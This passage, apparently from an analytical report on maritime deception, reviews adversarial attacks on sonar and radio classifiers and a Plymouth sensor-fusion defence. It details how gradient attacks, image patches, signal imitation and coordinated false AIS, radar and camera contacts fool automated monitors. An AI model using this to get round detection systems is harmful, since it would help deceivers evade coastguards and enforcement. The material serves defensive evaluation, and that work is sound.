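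In a student project, *Adversarial attacks and defenses on neural network whale classifiers*, Kurtin and Yu trained a network to detect right whales in spectrograms of underwater sound, then altered the spectrograms to fool it. Adversarial training combined with a strong blur of the image kept accuracy at 86% under the largest attacks, compared with about 92% on unaltered recordings. They left realistic attacks on the raw sound to future work.

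Kurtin and Yu also attacked the network without using its parameters, by training a substitute on its outputs for about 54,500 recordings. Strong FGSM changes computed on the substitute fooled the original network, but attacks designed to make the smallest possible change had no effect on it. An attacker at sea would probably need louder, more noticeable sounds than the white-box studies suggest.

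*Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things* (2026), a survey, gives two reasons why defences developed on land often fail underwater. Developers struggle to produce representative attack sounds for training, and the background changes so much that software that flags statistically odd inputs raises false alarms. A classifier can also mistake the clicks of whales and dolphins for machinery.

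A newer approach, described in *From Signals to Evidence*, connects a sonar network to a large language model so that it can report physical features as evidence along with a label. This could let an analyst catch a perturbation, for instance if the label were "harmless" but the description listed a submarine's tones. It would help less against a decoy like MOSS, because an accurate description of a good imitation would also fit a submarine.

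### What public evidence can't show about naval sonar

The public collections contain recordings of ferries, tugs, tankers, fishing boats and similar civilian vessels. Navies keep secret their recordings of warships and submarines, the accuracy of their classifiers and the quality of their current decoys. MOSS shows that the US Navy could reproduce a submarine's sound fairly well half a century ago, but not whether a present-day classifier would label the imitation as a submarine.

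Naval equipment also differs from the systems in these studies. Bassett and colleagues simulated one fixed hydrophone, and the ShipsEar and DeepShip recordings give a network a single channel of sound. A warship can tow a long line of hydrophones and compare the tiny differences in when a sound reaches each one. According to the second part of *From Signals to Evidence*, on detection, most ordinary audio networks are insensitive to the weak signals for which this matters, because they were designed for sounds that people can hear clearly. Whether an attack on an ordinary audio network succeeds or fails may therefore reveal little about how a naval one would perform.

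As with painted hulls and radar reflectors, the lack of public failures doesn't show that naval classifiers are safe. The fall from over 90% to below 25% on ShipsEar was measured on four research networks, and the attackers had every parameter and could edit the spectrogram directly, so it isn't an estimate of how naval classifiers would perform.

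## Checking a broadcast against the radio signal that carried it

Land antennas received the tanker Tivy Gold's messages hundreds of miles from its claimed positions, beyond the range of its radio. Investigators can make more precise checks using when the signal reaches each antenna and how the transmitter's hardware distorts it, because the sender has much less control over these than over the contents of an AIS message. A sender also can't produce a valid digital signature without the secret key.

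| Check | What a pass shows | A deception it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Locating the transmitter | A transmitter was near the claimed position | Another vessel there is broadcasting in the ship's name |
| Radio fingerprinting | The message probably came from the ship's usual device | The crew lies through its own transmitter |
| Authentication | The sender had the ship's key | The crew signs a false message |

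None of these checks tests the ship's navigation receiver or reveals its cargo. A tanker under GNSS spoofing can broadcast a wrong position even though its radio fingerprint is right and its messages could be correctly signed. Locating its transmitter would show that the position was wrong, but not who caused the error.

### Arrival times and Doppler shift

A radio signal travels about 300 metres per microsecond. If two antennas with synchronised clocks receive the same message, the difference in arrival times shows how much farther the transmitter is from one than from the other:

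$$t_B - t_A = \frac{r_B - r_A}{c}$$

Suppose antennas A and B are 60 km apart, and a tanker claims to be 25 km from A and 55 km from B. Its message should reach B 100 microseconds after it reaches A. If it arrives only 20 microseconds later, the transmitter is 6 km farther from B than from A, not the claimed 30 km. Moving a transmitter changes this difference by at most twice the distance moved, so the real transmitter must be at least 12 km from the claimed position.

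Two antennas can only narrow the transmitter's position to a curve called a hyperbola, because every point on the curve gives the same difference in arrival time. A third antenna adds a second curve, and the transmitter lies where the curves cross. The timing has to be precise, since an error of one microsecond changes the calculated difference in distance by 300 metres. A single AIS bit lasts 104 microseconds, which is longer than the entire delay in this example.

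A satellite can also use the Doppler shift, the change in frequency caused by its motion:

$$\Delta f = \frac{f\,v_r}{c}$$

Here $v_r$ is the speed at which the satellite approaches the transmitter. Suppose a ship reports its position as the point the satellite is passing at its closest, where the Doppler shift should be zero. The satellite instead measures the 162 MHz signal 1,000 Hz too high, which means it is approaching the transmitter at 1.85 km per second. If the satellite is moving at 7.5 km per second and is 800 km from the transmitter, the transmitter is roughly 200 km farther along the satellite's path. A badly tuned transmitter could also shift the frequency, but its error stays roughly constant while the Doppler shift changes during the pass, so comparing several messages can distinguish the two causes.

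The commercial satellite operator described by Grimm and colleagues covers up to 300,000 square kilometres in a pass and locates transmitters with an accuracy of about one kilometre. When they simulated that accuracy, 95% of fixes fell within about 2 km of the transmitter. The tanker off southern Greece broadcast a position that was wrong by just over 6 km, so a fix would be accurate enough to expose it if a satellite passed during the transfer. Passes are about three hours apart, so the operator could easily miss a short transfer.

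If the satellite has located a ship's radar instead of its AIS transmitter, an analyst still has to decide which ship the radar belongs to, or whether that ship is broadcasting AIS at all. Grimm and colleagues used synthetic detections to test methods for finding "dark" ships, which are not broadcasting. Given two detections that had passed a first filter, one from a dark ship and one from a broadcasting ship, their best method ranked the dark ship as more suspicious about 90% of the time.

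### Recognising a transmitter by its imperfections

The tuning error that complicates a Doppler measurement can help identify a transmitter. Radios of the same model differ slightly because their oscillators run a little fast or slow and their amplifiers distort the signal differently. Radio fingerprinting uses a classifier to recognise these differences.

Abdul Razak, Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS*, tried this on ships in the Bosphorus. They enrolled 35 ships, meaning that they recorded the ships' transmissions as references, and tested the system at least ten days later on those ships and 32 others. The system works in four steps:

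1. The software groups transmissions by the MMSI they claim.
2. A neural network reduces the middle of each transmission, which doesn't include the MMSI, to 512 numbers.
3. The software measures how far these numbers are from the ten most similar reference transmissions. It then calculates $p$, the share of genuine transmissions that were even farther from their references.
4. It adds the result to a running total $g$ and raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold.

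The running total after transmission $t$ is

$$g_t = \max\left(0,\; g_{t-1} + \ln\frac{0.095}{p_t}\right)$$

An ordinary transmission with $p = 0.5$ lowers the total by 1.66, but the total never falls below zero. A transmission that looks stranger than 99% of genuine ones has $p = 0.01$ and adds 2.25. At a threshold of 37, about the average in the experiment, 17 such transmissions in a row would raise an alarm. No single transmission is decisive, but a moving ship transmits every 2 to 10 seconds, so the evidence accumulates within minutes.

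The software can compare a transmission with all enrolled ships, to detect an unknown device, or only with the ship whose MMSI it claims. The detection rates below are for runs of 50 transmissions, with about 5% false alarms:

| Who is transmitting | Compared with all enrolled ships | Compared with the claimed ship |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown device claiming a random enrolled ship | 88.8% | 97.9% |
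| Unknown device claiming the enrolled ship it most resembles | 88.8% | 58.0% |
| Enrolled ship claiming another at random | No better than chance | 98.4% |
| Enrolled ship claiming the one it most resembles | No better than chance | 93.5% |

A receiver would need both comparisons, and Abdul Razak and colleagues didn't test them together.

A 5% false-alarm rate is also high for continuous use. When the detector ran continuously at a threshold of 38.7, it wrongly flagged genuine ships about once every 433 transmissions. For a ship under way, that means a false alarm every 14 to 72 minutes. In a busy strait, such an alarm could justify an operator looking at a ship but not stopping it.

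### What changes with the day, the channel and the receiver

The fingerprints remained fairly distinctive over ten days. Given one random run from an unknown ship and one from an enrolled ship, the system scored the unknown ship higher 96.7% of the time in the enrolment session and 95.6% at least ten days later. But the scores of genuine ships had shifted, so a threshold set for 5% false alarms on the first recordings produced 20.9% on the later ones. Resetting it with less than five hours of new traffic from enrolled ships brought the rate down to 5.3%. The new traffic has to be genuine, because an impostor's broadcasts in it could raise the threshold and make later impostors harder to detect.

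AIS alternates between two radio channels, and the result was almost the same on both, at 95.6% and 94.9%. Adding strong noise reduced it to 85.4%.

All the recordings came from one receiver, so the experiment doesn't show how well these fingerprints would work elsewhere. An earlier network by Deng and colleagues had recognised 50 ships at a wharf in Xiamen, China, with up to 96.3% accuracy. When Abdul Razak and colleagues rebuilt it and trained it on their Bosphorus recordings, its accuracy was 75.6%. They had no access to the original code, so differences between the two versions may explain part of the drop.

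The classifier could also have learned a ship's usual position or course instead of its hardware. To test this, the researchers trained it on only the end of each transmission, which contains no identity, position or movement data. It still ranked unknown ships above enrolled ones 87.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% when it was trained on an equally short piece that included position and course. So most of the result doesn't depend on message content.

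The reference labels are a bigger problem, because they are the MMSIs that the ships broadcast. If the system had enrolled the New Konk while that ship was posing as the Mouson 328, it would have stored the New Konk's transmitter as the Mouson 328's, and the real Mouson 328 would then have looked like the impostor. An agency needs to confirm a ship's identity some other way, such as during a port inspection, before storing its fingerprint.

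Satellite companies keep their recordings of navigation radars private, so outsiders can't check how reliably the companies recognise the same radar on a different day or from a different satellite.

### Attacks on classifiers of radio signals

The Bosphorus impostors changed the identity in their messages but didn't disguise their hardware. A more capable attacker could alter the radio signal itself to fool the classifier.

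Zhang, Krunz and Ditzler (2024), at the University of Arizona, studied such changes in *Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning-Based Classifiers of Wireless Signals*. They trained four networks to distinguish Wi-Fi from two kinds of mobile-phone signal, and attacked both these and a network that recognises 11 modulation schemes, the ways radios encode bits. They used FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label.

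All three attacks reduced accuracy, and PGD was stronger than FGSM. The network that was most accurate without an attack, at 97%, did worst of the four when the changes were large. The attacks were weaker when the attacker had trained a different kind of network from the defender's. Even then, they reduced the accuracy of the network that recognises modulation schemes more than random noise of the same power did.

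Zhang and colleagues ran these attacks on a computer, using simulated signals and a public dataset, not over the air. None of the signals was maritime, and the study didn't test whether networks could identify individual transmitters. The attacker in the study adds interference to someone else's signal, whereas someone forging an AIS message controls the whole transmission and doesn't need to time the interference to match another radio.

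*Collusion-Driven Impersonation Attack on Channel-Resistant RF Fingerprinting* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to imitate a particular device. The attack targets fingerprints designed to look the same wherever the receiver is. That design makes the fingerprints more reliable, but it also lets an attacker practise elsewhere. An accomplice with a second receiver compares the imitation with the real device and reports the differences, and the attacker adjusts the imitation until they are small enough. In simulations, the imitation succeeded in over 95% of attempts under most conditions. However, the accomplice knew the defender's classifier, and the researchers tested neither real transmissions nor maritime signals.

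In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) went further by transmitting their imitations. Their software estimates eight of a Bluetooth device's hardware errors from its transmissions and adds them to a new message of the attacker's choice. The attacker needs no access to the defender's receiver or classifier. When the imitations were fed directly into the classifier, they passed for the intended device more than 97% of the time with 12 known devices, but only 40–50% with 31.

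The researchers tested the attack over the air at distances of up to 7 metres, and it worked less well as the signal weakened. After they corrected for their own transmitter's errors, the results were close to those from direct injection.

PGD on its own worked poorly. A small change to the signal did hardly better than guessing. A larger one fooled the classifier about 63% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of it, but corrupted 14.6% of the bits. That would be about 25 wrong bits in a 168-bit AIS position report, and a receiver would normally discard the message.

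These imitations might also work on AIS, which uses closely related modulation. But when Abdul Razak and colleagues gave their detector only 14 standard measurements of hardware errors, it ranked unknown ships above enrolled ones just 56% of the time. Their neural network must therefore use other features of the signal, and copying eight hardware errors might not reproduce them. They didn't test such an imitation. The Bluetooth classifier also had an easier task in one respect, because it had to name one of its known devices and couldn't reject a signal as unfamiliar. Still, the over-the-air result is a good reason not to treat a matching fingerprint as proof of identity.

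### Signing the message

A digital signature depends on a secret key rather than on hardware quirks. *CABBA* (2023) proposes a way for receivers to check who holds a key in ADS-B, the aircraft equivalent of AIS. An authority signs the aircraft's public key. The aircraft uses the matching secret key to sign a second, temporary key, which receivers use to authenticate its messages. A receiver that knows the authority's public key can check both signatures. *UAV Traffic Management* (2022) explains that signatures suit broadcasts because the sender signs once and every receiver can check the signature.

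AIS has little room for signatures. A CABBA signature takes 512 bits, so adding one to every AIS position report would roughly quadruple the report's length. *SOS* (2018), another proposal for aircraft, saves space by checking messages in batches. The aircraft sends a short code calculated from a batch with a secret key, then releases the key so that receivers can verify the whole batch. The ordinary messages keep their format, but receivers have to wait for the key. A maritime version would also need to sign the full date and time, or someone could replay an old message with its valid signature.

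As of late 2026, AIS has no authentication. *Cybersecurity Challenges and Vulnerabilities of the Automatic Identification System in Maritime Transport* (Cichocki and Neumann, 2026) recommends adding it to AIS and its successor, the VHF Data Exchange System (VDES). Each AIS message does include a checksum, contrary to what the paper says, but it only catches accidental errors, because a forger can calculate the correct checksum for a false message.

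VDES carries more data than AIS, and Marine Link says its design adds authentication to reduce the risk of spoofing. In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted rules that let ships carry VDES instead of AIS. The rules take effect on 1 January 2028, according to *SC No 8 of 2026* (2026), a circular from Singapore's port authority, MPA. *IMO MSC 111*, a summary by the ship certification company DNV, says that carrying VDES remains voluntary and that AIS is one of VDES's four components. So the rules don't guarantee that every position report will be signed from 2028.

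The main obstacle to signing AIS messages is existing equipment. *Attacking (and defending) the Maritime Radar System* (2022) notes that international rules have required AIS on larger ships since 2002, and old AIS sets cannot sign messages or check signatures. As long as unsigned messages remain legal, a forger can imitate an old set by leaving out the signature. An agency could treat a missing signature as suspicious only if it knew that the ship normally signs its messages.

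Replacing the equipment could take decades. *IMO panel moves digital navigation rules closer to approval* gives a timetable for a separate change, from analogue to digital voice radio, starting with planning in 2025 and ending with equipment replacement between 2032 and 2045.

Someone also has to issue and manage the keys. If each flag state did this, every receiver would need an up-to-date list of trusted authorities, and a careless or dishonest registry could give a valid key to the wrong ship. The authority would have to cancel keys when a crew lost one or a ship was sent for scrap, then get that information to ships with poor internet connections. With such a system, the New Konk would have needed the Mouson 328's secret key to sign messages as that ship.

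## Cross-checking sensors in the Plymouth experiments

Ships do not yet sign their messages, but a vessel or coastguard station can check a broadcast against its own radar and camera. Walter, Barrett and Tam built software that does this automatically, described in *Preventing Adversarial AI Attacks Against Autonomous Situational Awareness* (2025). They tested it with data from Bauza, an uncrewed vessel that the University of Plymouth runs from a remote operations centre. On several days between 2022 and 2024, off Cawsand near Plymouth, they recorded Bauza's camera feed and its radar, AIS and chart displays, then labelled the recordings by hand.

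The software combines the three inputs into one image and runs three copies of YOLOv8, a small object-detection model, on it. The first is trained to detect AIS symbols, the second to detect radar echoes, and the third to detect vessels in the camera picture. Each detection, or contact, has a box, a class and a confidence score. Three checks then raise or lower that score.

### Agreement, position and size

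The software first looks for the same contact on the other sensors. For example, a ship that sends an AIS report from within radar range should have a radar echo, and a large vessel visible on camera should also appear on radar.

It then compares positions. AIS and radar contacts share a chart, but the camera sees the sea from the side, so the software has to convert chart positions into image positions. It uses a homography, a set of nine numbers that maps one flat surface onto another:

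$$x' = \frac{h_{11}x + h_{12}y + h_{13}}{h_{31}x + h_{32}y + h_{33}}, \qquad y' = \frac{h_{21}x + h_{22}y + h_{23}}{h_{31}x + h_{32}y + h_{33}}$$

Here $(x, y)$ is a point on the chart and $(x', y')$ is where it should appear in the picture. The division makes distant boats appear closer together near the horizon, as they do in a photograph. Because the mapping is imprecise, the software treats each position as the centre of a bell curve and accepts contacts that lie reasonably close to it.

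On a small vessel, the margin of error for distances estimated from a camera has to be wide. If the camera is 3 metres above the water, a boat 200 metres away appears 0.86° below the horizontal and one 2 kilometres away appears 0.09° below it. One degree of pitch shifts the image by more than the difference between those angles. Unless the software corrects for pitch, a camera contact's bearing is much more reliable than its distance.

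The third check compares the ship's length and width, as given in its AIS message, with the measured size of its radar echo. A support vector machine, a simple classifier that draws a boundary between two groups of examples, labels the pair plausible or anomalous. Walter and colleagues added this check because somebody could broadcast a tanker's identity from beside a buoy. The buoy would produce an echo in the right place, but one too small for a tanker.

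### A fixed step up or down

Each check adds a fixed amount to the contact's confidence if the contact passes and subtracts the same amount if it fails. With $s^{(k)} = +1$ for a pass and $-1$ for a failure, check $k$ gives

$$C^{(k)} = \min\left(\max\left(C^{(k-1)} + \delta^{(k)} s^{(k)},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

where $\delta^{(k)}$ is the size of the step, which the developer chooses. The outer functions keep the score between 0 and 1. The paper also gives a single formula for the final score:

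$$C^{\text{final}} = \min\left(\max\left(C^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \delta^{(k)} s^{(k)},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

The paper presents these as the same method, but they can give different answers. Take a contact that starts at 0.75, passes the first two checks and fails the third, with steps of 0.3 (a value the paper uses as an example):

| Check | Result | Score limited after each step | Score limited once, at the end |
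|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Agreement | Pass | 1.0 (cut from 1.05) | 1.05 |
| Position | Pass | 1.0 (cut from 1.3) | 1.35 |
| Size | Fail | 0.7 | 1.0 (cut from 1.05) |

The false tanker beside the buoy should pass the first two checks and fail the third, which compares sizes. One version of the rule would then lower the tanker's confidence score by 0.05, while the other would raise it to the maximum. A failed size check lowers the score by one step at most, however much the sizes differ.

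The detectors report nothing below a confidence of 0.3. A developer can make the size step larger, but it would have to exceed 0.7 in the first version and 1.05 in the second to push this contact below that threshold. The order of the results also matters in the first version, because the same results in the order fail, pass, pass would give 1.0.

The software only displays the score, and the operator decides what to do. When contacts match, their boxes turn green, so a false contact that passes two checks could look more convincing to the operator than it would with no checks.

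### Four experiments

Walter and colleagues compared the fused system with a baseline, the same detectors without the three checks. They scored both by mean squared error:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (C_i - t_i)^2$$

where $t_i$ is 1 for a real contact and 0 for a false one. A system that gives a false contact a confidence of 0.7 has an error of 0.49 on it, so lower is better.

| Test | Sample | Fused | Baseline | Reduction | Other defence |
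|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 300 scenes | 0.121 | 0.171 | 29% | |
| Perturbed images | 100 scenes | 0.323 | 0.499 | 35% | JPEG compression: 0.195 |
| Camera patches | Not stated | 0.000 | 0.254 | 100% | Adversarial training: 0.199 |
| One false AIS or radar contact | 100 scenes | 0.000 | 0.513 | 100% | |
| Three false contacts | 100 scenes | 0.514 | 0.645 | 20% | |
| Five false contacts | 100 scenes | 0.444 | 0.622 | 29% | |

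Without an attack, the checks raised average confidence in real contacts from 0.62 to 0.75 but also made the results more uneven. The smallest and largest errors differed by 0.775, so the fused system's confidence in a real contact was 0.225 or lower at least once, which is below the level at which the detectors report a contact.

In the second test, the researchers altered the images so that the AIS and radar detectors would detect contacts that didn't exist. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which starts with 50 patterns and repeatedly keeps and recombines the most effective ones. It needs only the detectors' confidence scores, not their gradients. Fusion reduced the average confidence in these contacts from 0.69 to 0.54, so an operator would still see a fairly confident false alarm.

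The software's design probably explains part of this. All three detectors read the same image, so one altered image can create an AIS contact and a radar contact at once, and these confirm each other if they are close enough.

JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, including much of the perturbation, reduced the error by 61%, but its results varied more from scene to scene. Walter and colleagues object that compression can erase distant boats and does nothing against false broadcasts. Both objections are fair, though Walter and colleagues don't report how many real boats compression hid in their own recordings. They also note that a developer could combine compression with fusion.

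In the third test, the attacker knew the camera detector and used PGD to compute patches that made it detect vessels where there were none. Adversarial training on 197 other patches helped only a little. The paper doesn't state how many test images it used, but it reports a p-value of 8.329 × 10⁻¹⁸. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired scores, gives that value for 98 pairs that all favour the same system, so there were probably 98 test images.

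The fused system gave every patch a confidence of exactly zero, but this result is due more to the rule than to any close examination of the patch. Each failed check subtracts 0.3, so any contact that starts below 0.9 and fails all three checks ends at zero. The baseline's average confidence was about 0.5. The attack affected only the camera, so no false contact had support from AIS or radar.

### One false contact, then three

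The paper's abstract reports a reduction in loss of up to 100% for spoofing, but that figure comes from scenes with a single false contact. The reduction was 20% with three false contacts and 29% with five.

Those percentages may still overstate how well the system performs. With three false contacts, the fused system's average confidence in them was 0.69, compared with 0.80 for the baseline. Half of the fused system's scores were about 0.77 or higher, so an operator would have little reason to doubt most of the false contacts.

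The defence worked best by far against a single false contact, and better against five than against three. Walter and colleagues argue that more false contacts improve the defence by giving the checks more information, but their results support this only for the step from three to five. The single contact was probably easiest to handle because there was no other false contact for it to match. With three, a false AIS report may lie near a false echo, and the software then counts each as confirmation of the other. Separate results for false contacts that matched and those that didn't would test this explanation, but the paper doesn't give them.

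The researchers added the false AIS signals and radar echoes to the data without transmitting anything. They also ran demonstrations at sea, because their earlier work had given them reason to distrust laboratory results. *Adversarial AI Testcases for Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a study of attacks on real vessels, found that the effects varied in real conditions. The scores in the table come from the controlled tests.

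The fused system took 0.28 seconds per image, almost three times as long as the baseline. Ships move slowly enough that this hardly matters.

### Sensors that fail together

The usual argument for fusion, or combining data from several sensors, is that an attacker has to fool them all at once. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Securing our oceans challenges and opportunities for autonomous maritime vehicles* warns that AI with a single input, such as a camera, is particularly vulnerable. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving vehicles, cites benchmarks in which fusion made systems more robust against attacks on one sensor.

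Known cases at sea also support cross-checking. The Black Sea tankers that repeated frozen coordinates falsified only AIS messages, as did whoever created HMS Defender's false track towards Sevastopol. A radar within range of the claimed positions would have shown no matching ship, so fusion would catch this kind of deception where such a sensor is available.

How much protection the extra sensors add depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a deceiver has a 20% chance of fooling each of three sensors. If the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. Now add a 5% chance of some common cause that defeats all of them. In general,

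$$P(\text{all fail}) = c + (1 - c)\,p_1 p_2 p_3$$

where $c$ is the chance of the common cause and $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ are the separate chances. The result is 5.8%, about seven times as high, and nearly all of it comes from $c$. A fourth independent sensor would hardly change it.

Satellite navigation is one such common cause. An AIS report gives a ship's position on the globe, while radar gives its distance and direction from Bauza. To compare the two, the software needs Bauza's own position, which normally comes from the same satellites. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (2026), a study of GPS spoofing in worldwide AIS traffic, notes that the false signals can shift ships' reported positions by kilometres. Winkel and colleagues found that several ships' reported positions often jump together to almost the same point.

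If Bauza's receiver jumped there too, the AIS contacts would pile up on its own position while their radar echoes stayed spread around it. Every honest ship nearby would fail the position check at once. If a false signal instead moved every receiver by the same displacement $d$, the check would notice nothing, because

$$(p_i + d) - (p_0 + d) = p_i - p_0$$

where $p_i$ is the other ship's true position and $p_0$ is Bauza's. The AIS reports and echoes would match perfectly on a chart that was wrong by several kilometres.

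Weather also affects several sensors at once. Heavy rain obscures the camera picture and clutters the radar display, and rough water can hide a small boat from both. This leaves less usable data to check an AIS report against, so a false report is harder to contradict.

Some fused systems rely so heavily on one sensor that the others offer little protection. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, tested five systems for cars, altering either the camera or the radar data but never both. In one system, CRN, strong motion blur in the camera image lowered the object-detection score by about 25%, while removing 70% of the radar points lowered it by about 3%.

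Zhou and colleagues explain that systems combining camera and radar often use the camera to propose objects and keep only the radar points that fit a proposal, so the radar can't restore an object the camera missed. The Plymouth software avoids this by running a separate detector for each sensor. An echo with no camera contact still appears on the display, but with lower confidence.

### A small boat without AIS

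The checks also rely on a real vessel appearing on every relevant sensor. Many small boats are not required to carry AIS, and wooden and fibreglass hulls reflect radar poorly, so an open boat might appear only on camera. If the software treats the missing AIS and radar contacts as failures, a boat that starts at 0.75 fails all three checks and ends at zero, the same score as a computed patch.

Walter and colleagues intend the software to penalise only contacts that should have appeared on another sensor. They write that in the patch test it effectively disregarded camera contacts that had no radar echo despite being large and close enough for radar to detect. But the published rule has only $+1$ and $-1$, with no value for cases where the check doesn't apply. The software also has to judge from the camera whether a contact is large enough for radar to detect, although the camera is the sensor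 in doubt.

A coastguard must not miss small boats or vessels without AIS, which include smugglers' craft, boats in distress and the kind of uncrewed attack boat that Reifschneider's port system was meant to spot. The clean recordings don't show how often the software would dismiss them, because the paper doesn't report their results separately. But the software scored one real contact at 0.225 or lower, so it can dismiss such vessels.

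A better rule would weigh a missing contact by how surprising it is. In terms of odds,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{no AIS} \mid \text{real vessel})}{P(\text{no AIS} \mid \text{false contact})}$$

A camera confidence of 0.75, taken as a probability, means odds of 3 to 1 that the vessel is real. Suppose that 2% of real tankers and 90% of real open boats have no AIS contact, and that camera patches never have one. If there is no AIS contact, the odds fall to 0.06 to 1 (about 6%) for an apparent tanker, but only to 2.7 to 1 (73%) for an apparent open boat. Subtracting a fixed 0.3 from the confidence would give 0.45 for both.

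These percentages are invented, and an agency would have to estimate the real ones for its own waters. Paolo and colleagues did something similar in their satellite study, where the matching score included the chance that the radar would detect a ship of a given length.

Other developers change the method when a sensor is missing. *NavEYE* (2026), a system for crewless surface vessels, first matches AIS reports with radar contacts and then matches the result with camera detections. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (2026) describes a step that picks a fusion method based on which sources are available. This approach is less likely to penalize a boat for lacking AIS, but it lets a deceiver who can silence a sensor choose which checks the system runs.

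### Attackers who know the checks

Walter and colleagues tested a basic fusion system with RedAI, the attack-testing framework they had presented in *A Red Teaming Framework for Securing AI in Maritime Autonomous Systems* (2023). A coordinated deception still fooled the system by matching false AIS messages to the radar and camera detections of a small object such as a buoy. They added the size check in response. They don't report a separate score for this attack against the finished system, and the attacker doesn't know about the checks in any of their four experiments.

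The Plymouth researchers base their defence on the assumption that radar is very hard to fake. Producing the echo of a tanker is difficult, and they argue that a decoy as large as the ship it imitates would bring little benefit. But a deceiver who only wants to create false traffic can claim to be a small vessel, and a small echo would match that claim.

Radar also measures width poorly at a distance. At a range of 2 kilometres, a small-craft radar with a beam 2° wide spreads any echo over about 70 metres, so a buoy with a good reflector can look as wide on the screen as a medium-sized ship. The size check should still expose a buoy presented as a 250-metre tanker lying side-on, but it is much less useful when the claimed length is 40 metres.

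Little of the research on cars has covered coordinated attacks. In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) examined 48 studies of attacks on vehicles' sensors. Only seven targeted fused systems, and some of those altered only one sensor. Sixteen of the 48 proposed fusion as a defence, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they described.

Khan and colleagues then simulated an attacker who knows roughly how the car's software aligns its camera with its lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. They inserted a picture of a pedestrian into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the lidar data. The detector accepted the fake pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car in the same scene. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan, 2026) also describes this way of making sensors register the same nonexistent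 object.

The published example is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers edited the data directly instead of building the lasers or transmitters that a real attack would need. They call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but their paper also lists it among detectors that use only lidar. If the version they tested used only lidar, the camera image had no effect on the result, and the test is little evidence about fusion.

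Any check for agreement between signals will accept false signals that agree. *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) states that its own cross-sensor check works only if an attacker can't falsify both a message and the sensor readings that would contradict it. The paper suggests using hardware that proves a reading hasn't been tampered with, or sensors that an attacker would have to reach by different routes.

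The Plymouth software does not meet the second suggestion when its detectors use the same image. Separate data feeds would remove that weakness, and checking where the AIS signal came from would add evidence that a buoy or a patch cannot supply. Nobody appears to have published a test at sea in which the attacker knows a maritime system's checks. In such a test, the attacker would place false AIS, radar and camera contacts together, and researchers would compare their scores with those of real vessels, including small boats without AIS.

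Even a system that passed would still miss a real ship that faked its identity but not its position. The New Konk, a real tanker, posed as the Mouson 328. If it reported its true position and plausible dimensions, Bauza's radar and camera would find a ship of about the right size in the right place, so it would pass all three checks and the software would draw a green box around it.

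## From an alert to proof in sanctions and fisheries enforcement

A classifier's alert is much stronger grounds for ordering a satellite image of a ship than for seizing it, mainly because few ships deceive anyone, so a flagged ship may well be honest. Ordering an image costs little if the alert is wrong. Boarding or seizing the ship can cost millions, and a court may ask for the evidence.

### Why most alerts are wrong

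All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 10,000 ships, 100 are deceiving the authorities. A classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,900 honest ships, or 495. It raises 585 alerts, of which 90 are correct, so its positive predictive value is about 15%. In general,

$$\text{positive predictive value} = \frac{rb}{rb + f(1-b)}$$

where $b$ is the share of ships that deceive, $r$ the share of deceivers that the classifier catches and $f$ the share of honest ships that it wrongly flags. This classifier is right about 95% of all ships, yet more than five out of six alerts are wrong.

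Suppose the deceivers learn what the classifier looks for, and it now catches only 30 of them:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 585 | 525 |
| Correct alerts | 90 (15%) | 30 (6%) |
| Ships cleared | 9,415 | 9,475 |
| Deceivers among the cleared ships | 10 (0.11%) | 70 (0.74%) |

A clearance is now about seven times as likely to be wrong. The agency might not notice, because the number of alerts has fallen by only 10%. Inspecting cleared ships at random would reveal the change, but slowly, because inspectors would find only one deceiver in about 135 ships, compared with one in about 940 before.

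### What each action requires

The law demands more evidence for some actions than for others. For a tanker suspected of breaking US sanctions, the standards are roughly these:

| Action | What the authority needs |
|---|---|
| Alert | A score above a threshold that somebody chose |
| US sanctions listing | "Reasonable cause to believe" that the ship qualifies |
| Boarding a foreign ship on the high seas | Reasonable grounds to suspect, for example, that it has no nationality |
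| Seizure under a US warrant | Probable cause |
| Permanent forfeiture in a US civil case | Normally, proof that the claim is more likely true than not |
| Criminal conviction | Proof beyond reasonable doubt, including proof that the accused acted wilfully |

The boarding rule comes from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which also entitles a boarded ship to compensation if the suspicion proves unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it.

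A government can seize a ship long before it has enough evidence to convict anyone. Seizure requires probable cause, which Barr and Colarossi (2026) call "a very low bar" in *High Seas Vessel Forfeitures Face Constitutional Headwinds*. Both are practising lawyers, and Barr is a former federal prosecutor. An article on gCaptain, a shipping news site, argues that seizing a ship takes far stronger evidence than a listing by the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury's sanctions office. That is doubtful, although a conviction does take far stronger evidence than a listing. The article promotes a ship-tracking platform called Theia.

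Courts don't convert these standards into percentages, but an alert that is right 15% of the time clearly falls short of "more likely than not". Even a correct alert may show only that a ship reported a false position, whereas a sanctions case depends on what the ship carried, who profited and, for a conviction, what the accused knew.

### The seizure of the Skipper

The tanker that seemed to drift off Guyana in late 2025 was the Skipper, a 333-metre ship carrying about 1.8 million barrels of Venezuelan crude. OFAC had listed it in November 2022, when it was called the Adisa, so the false track can't have been a reason for the listing.

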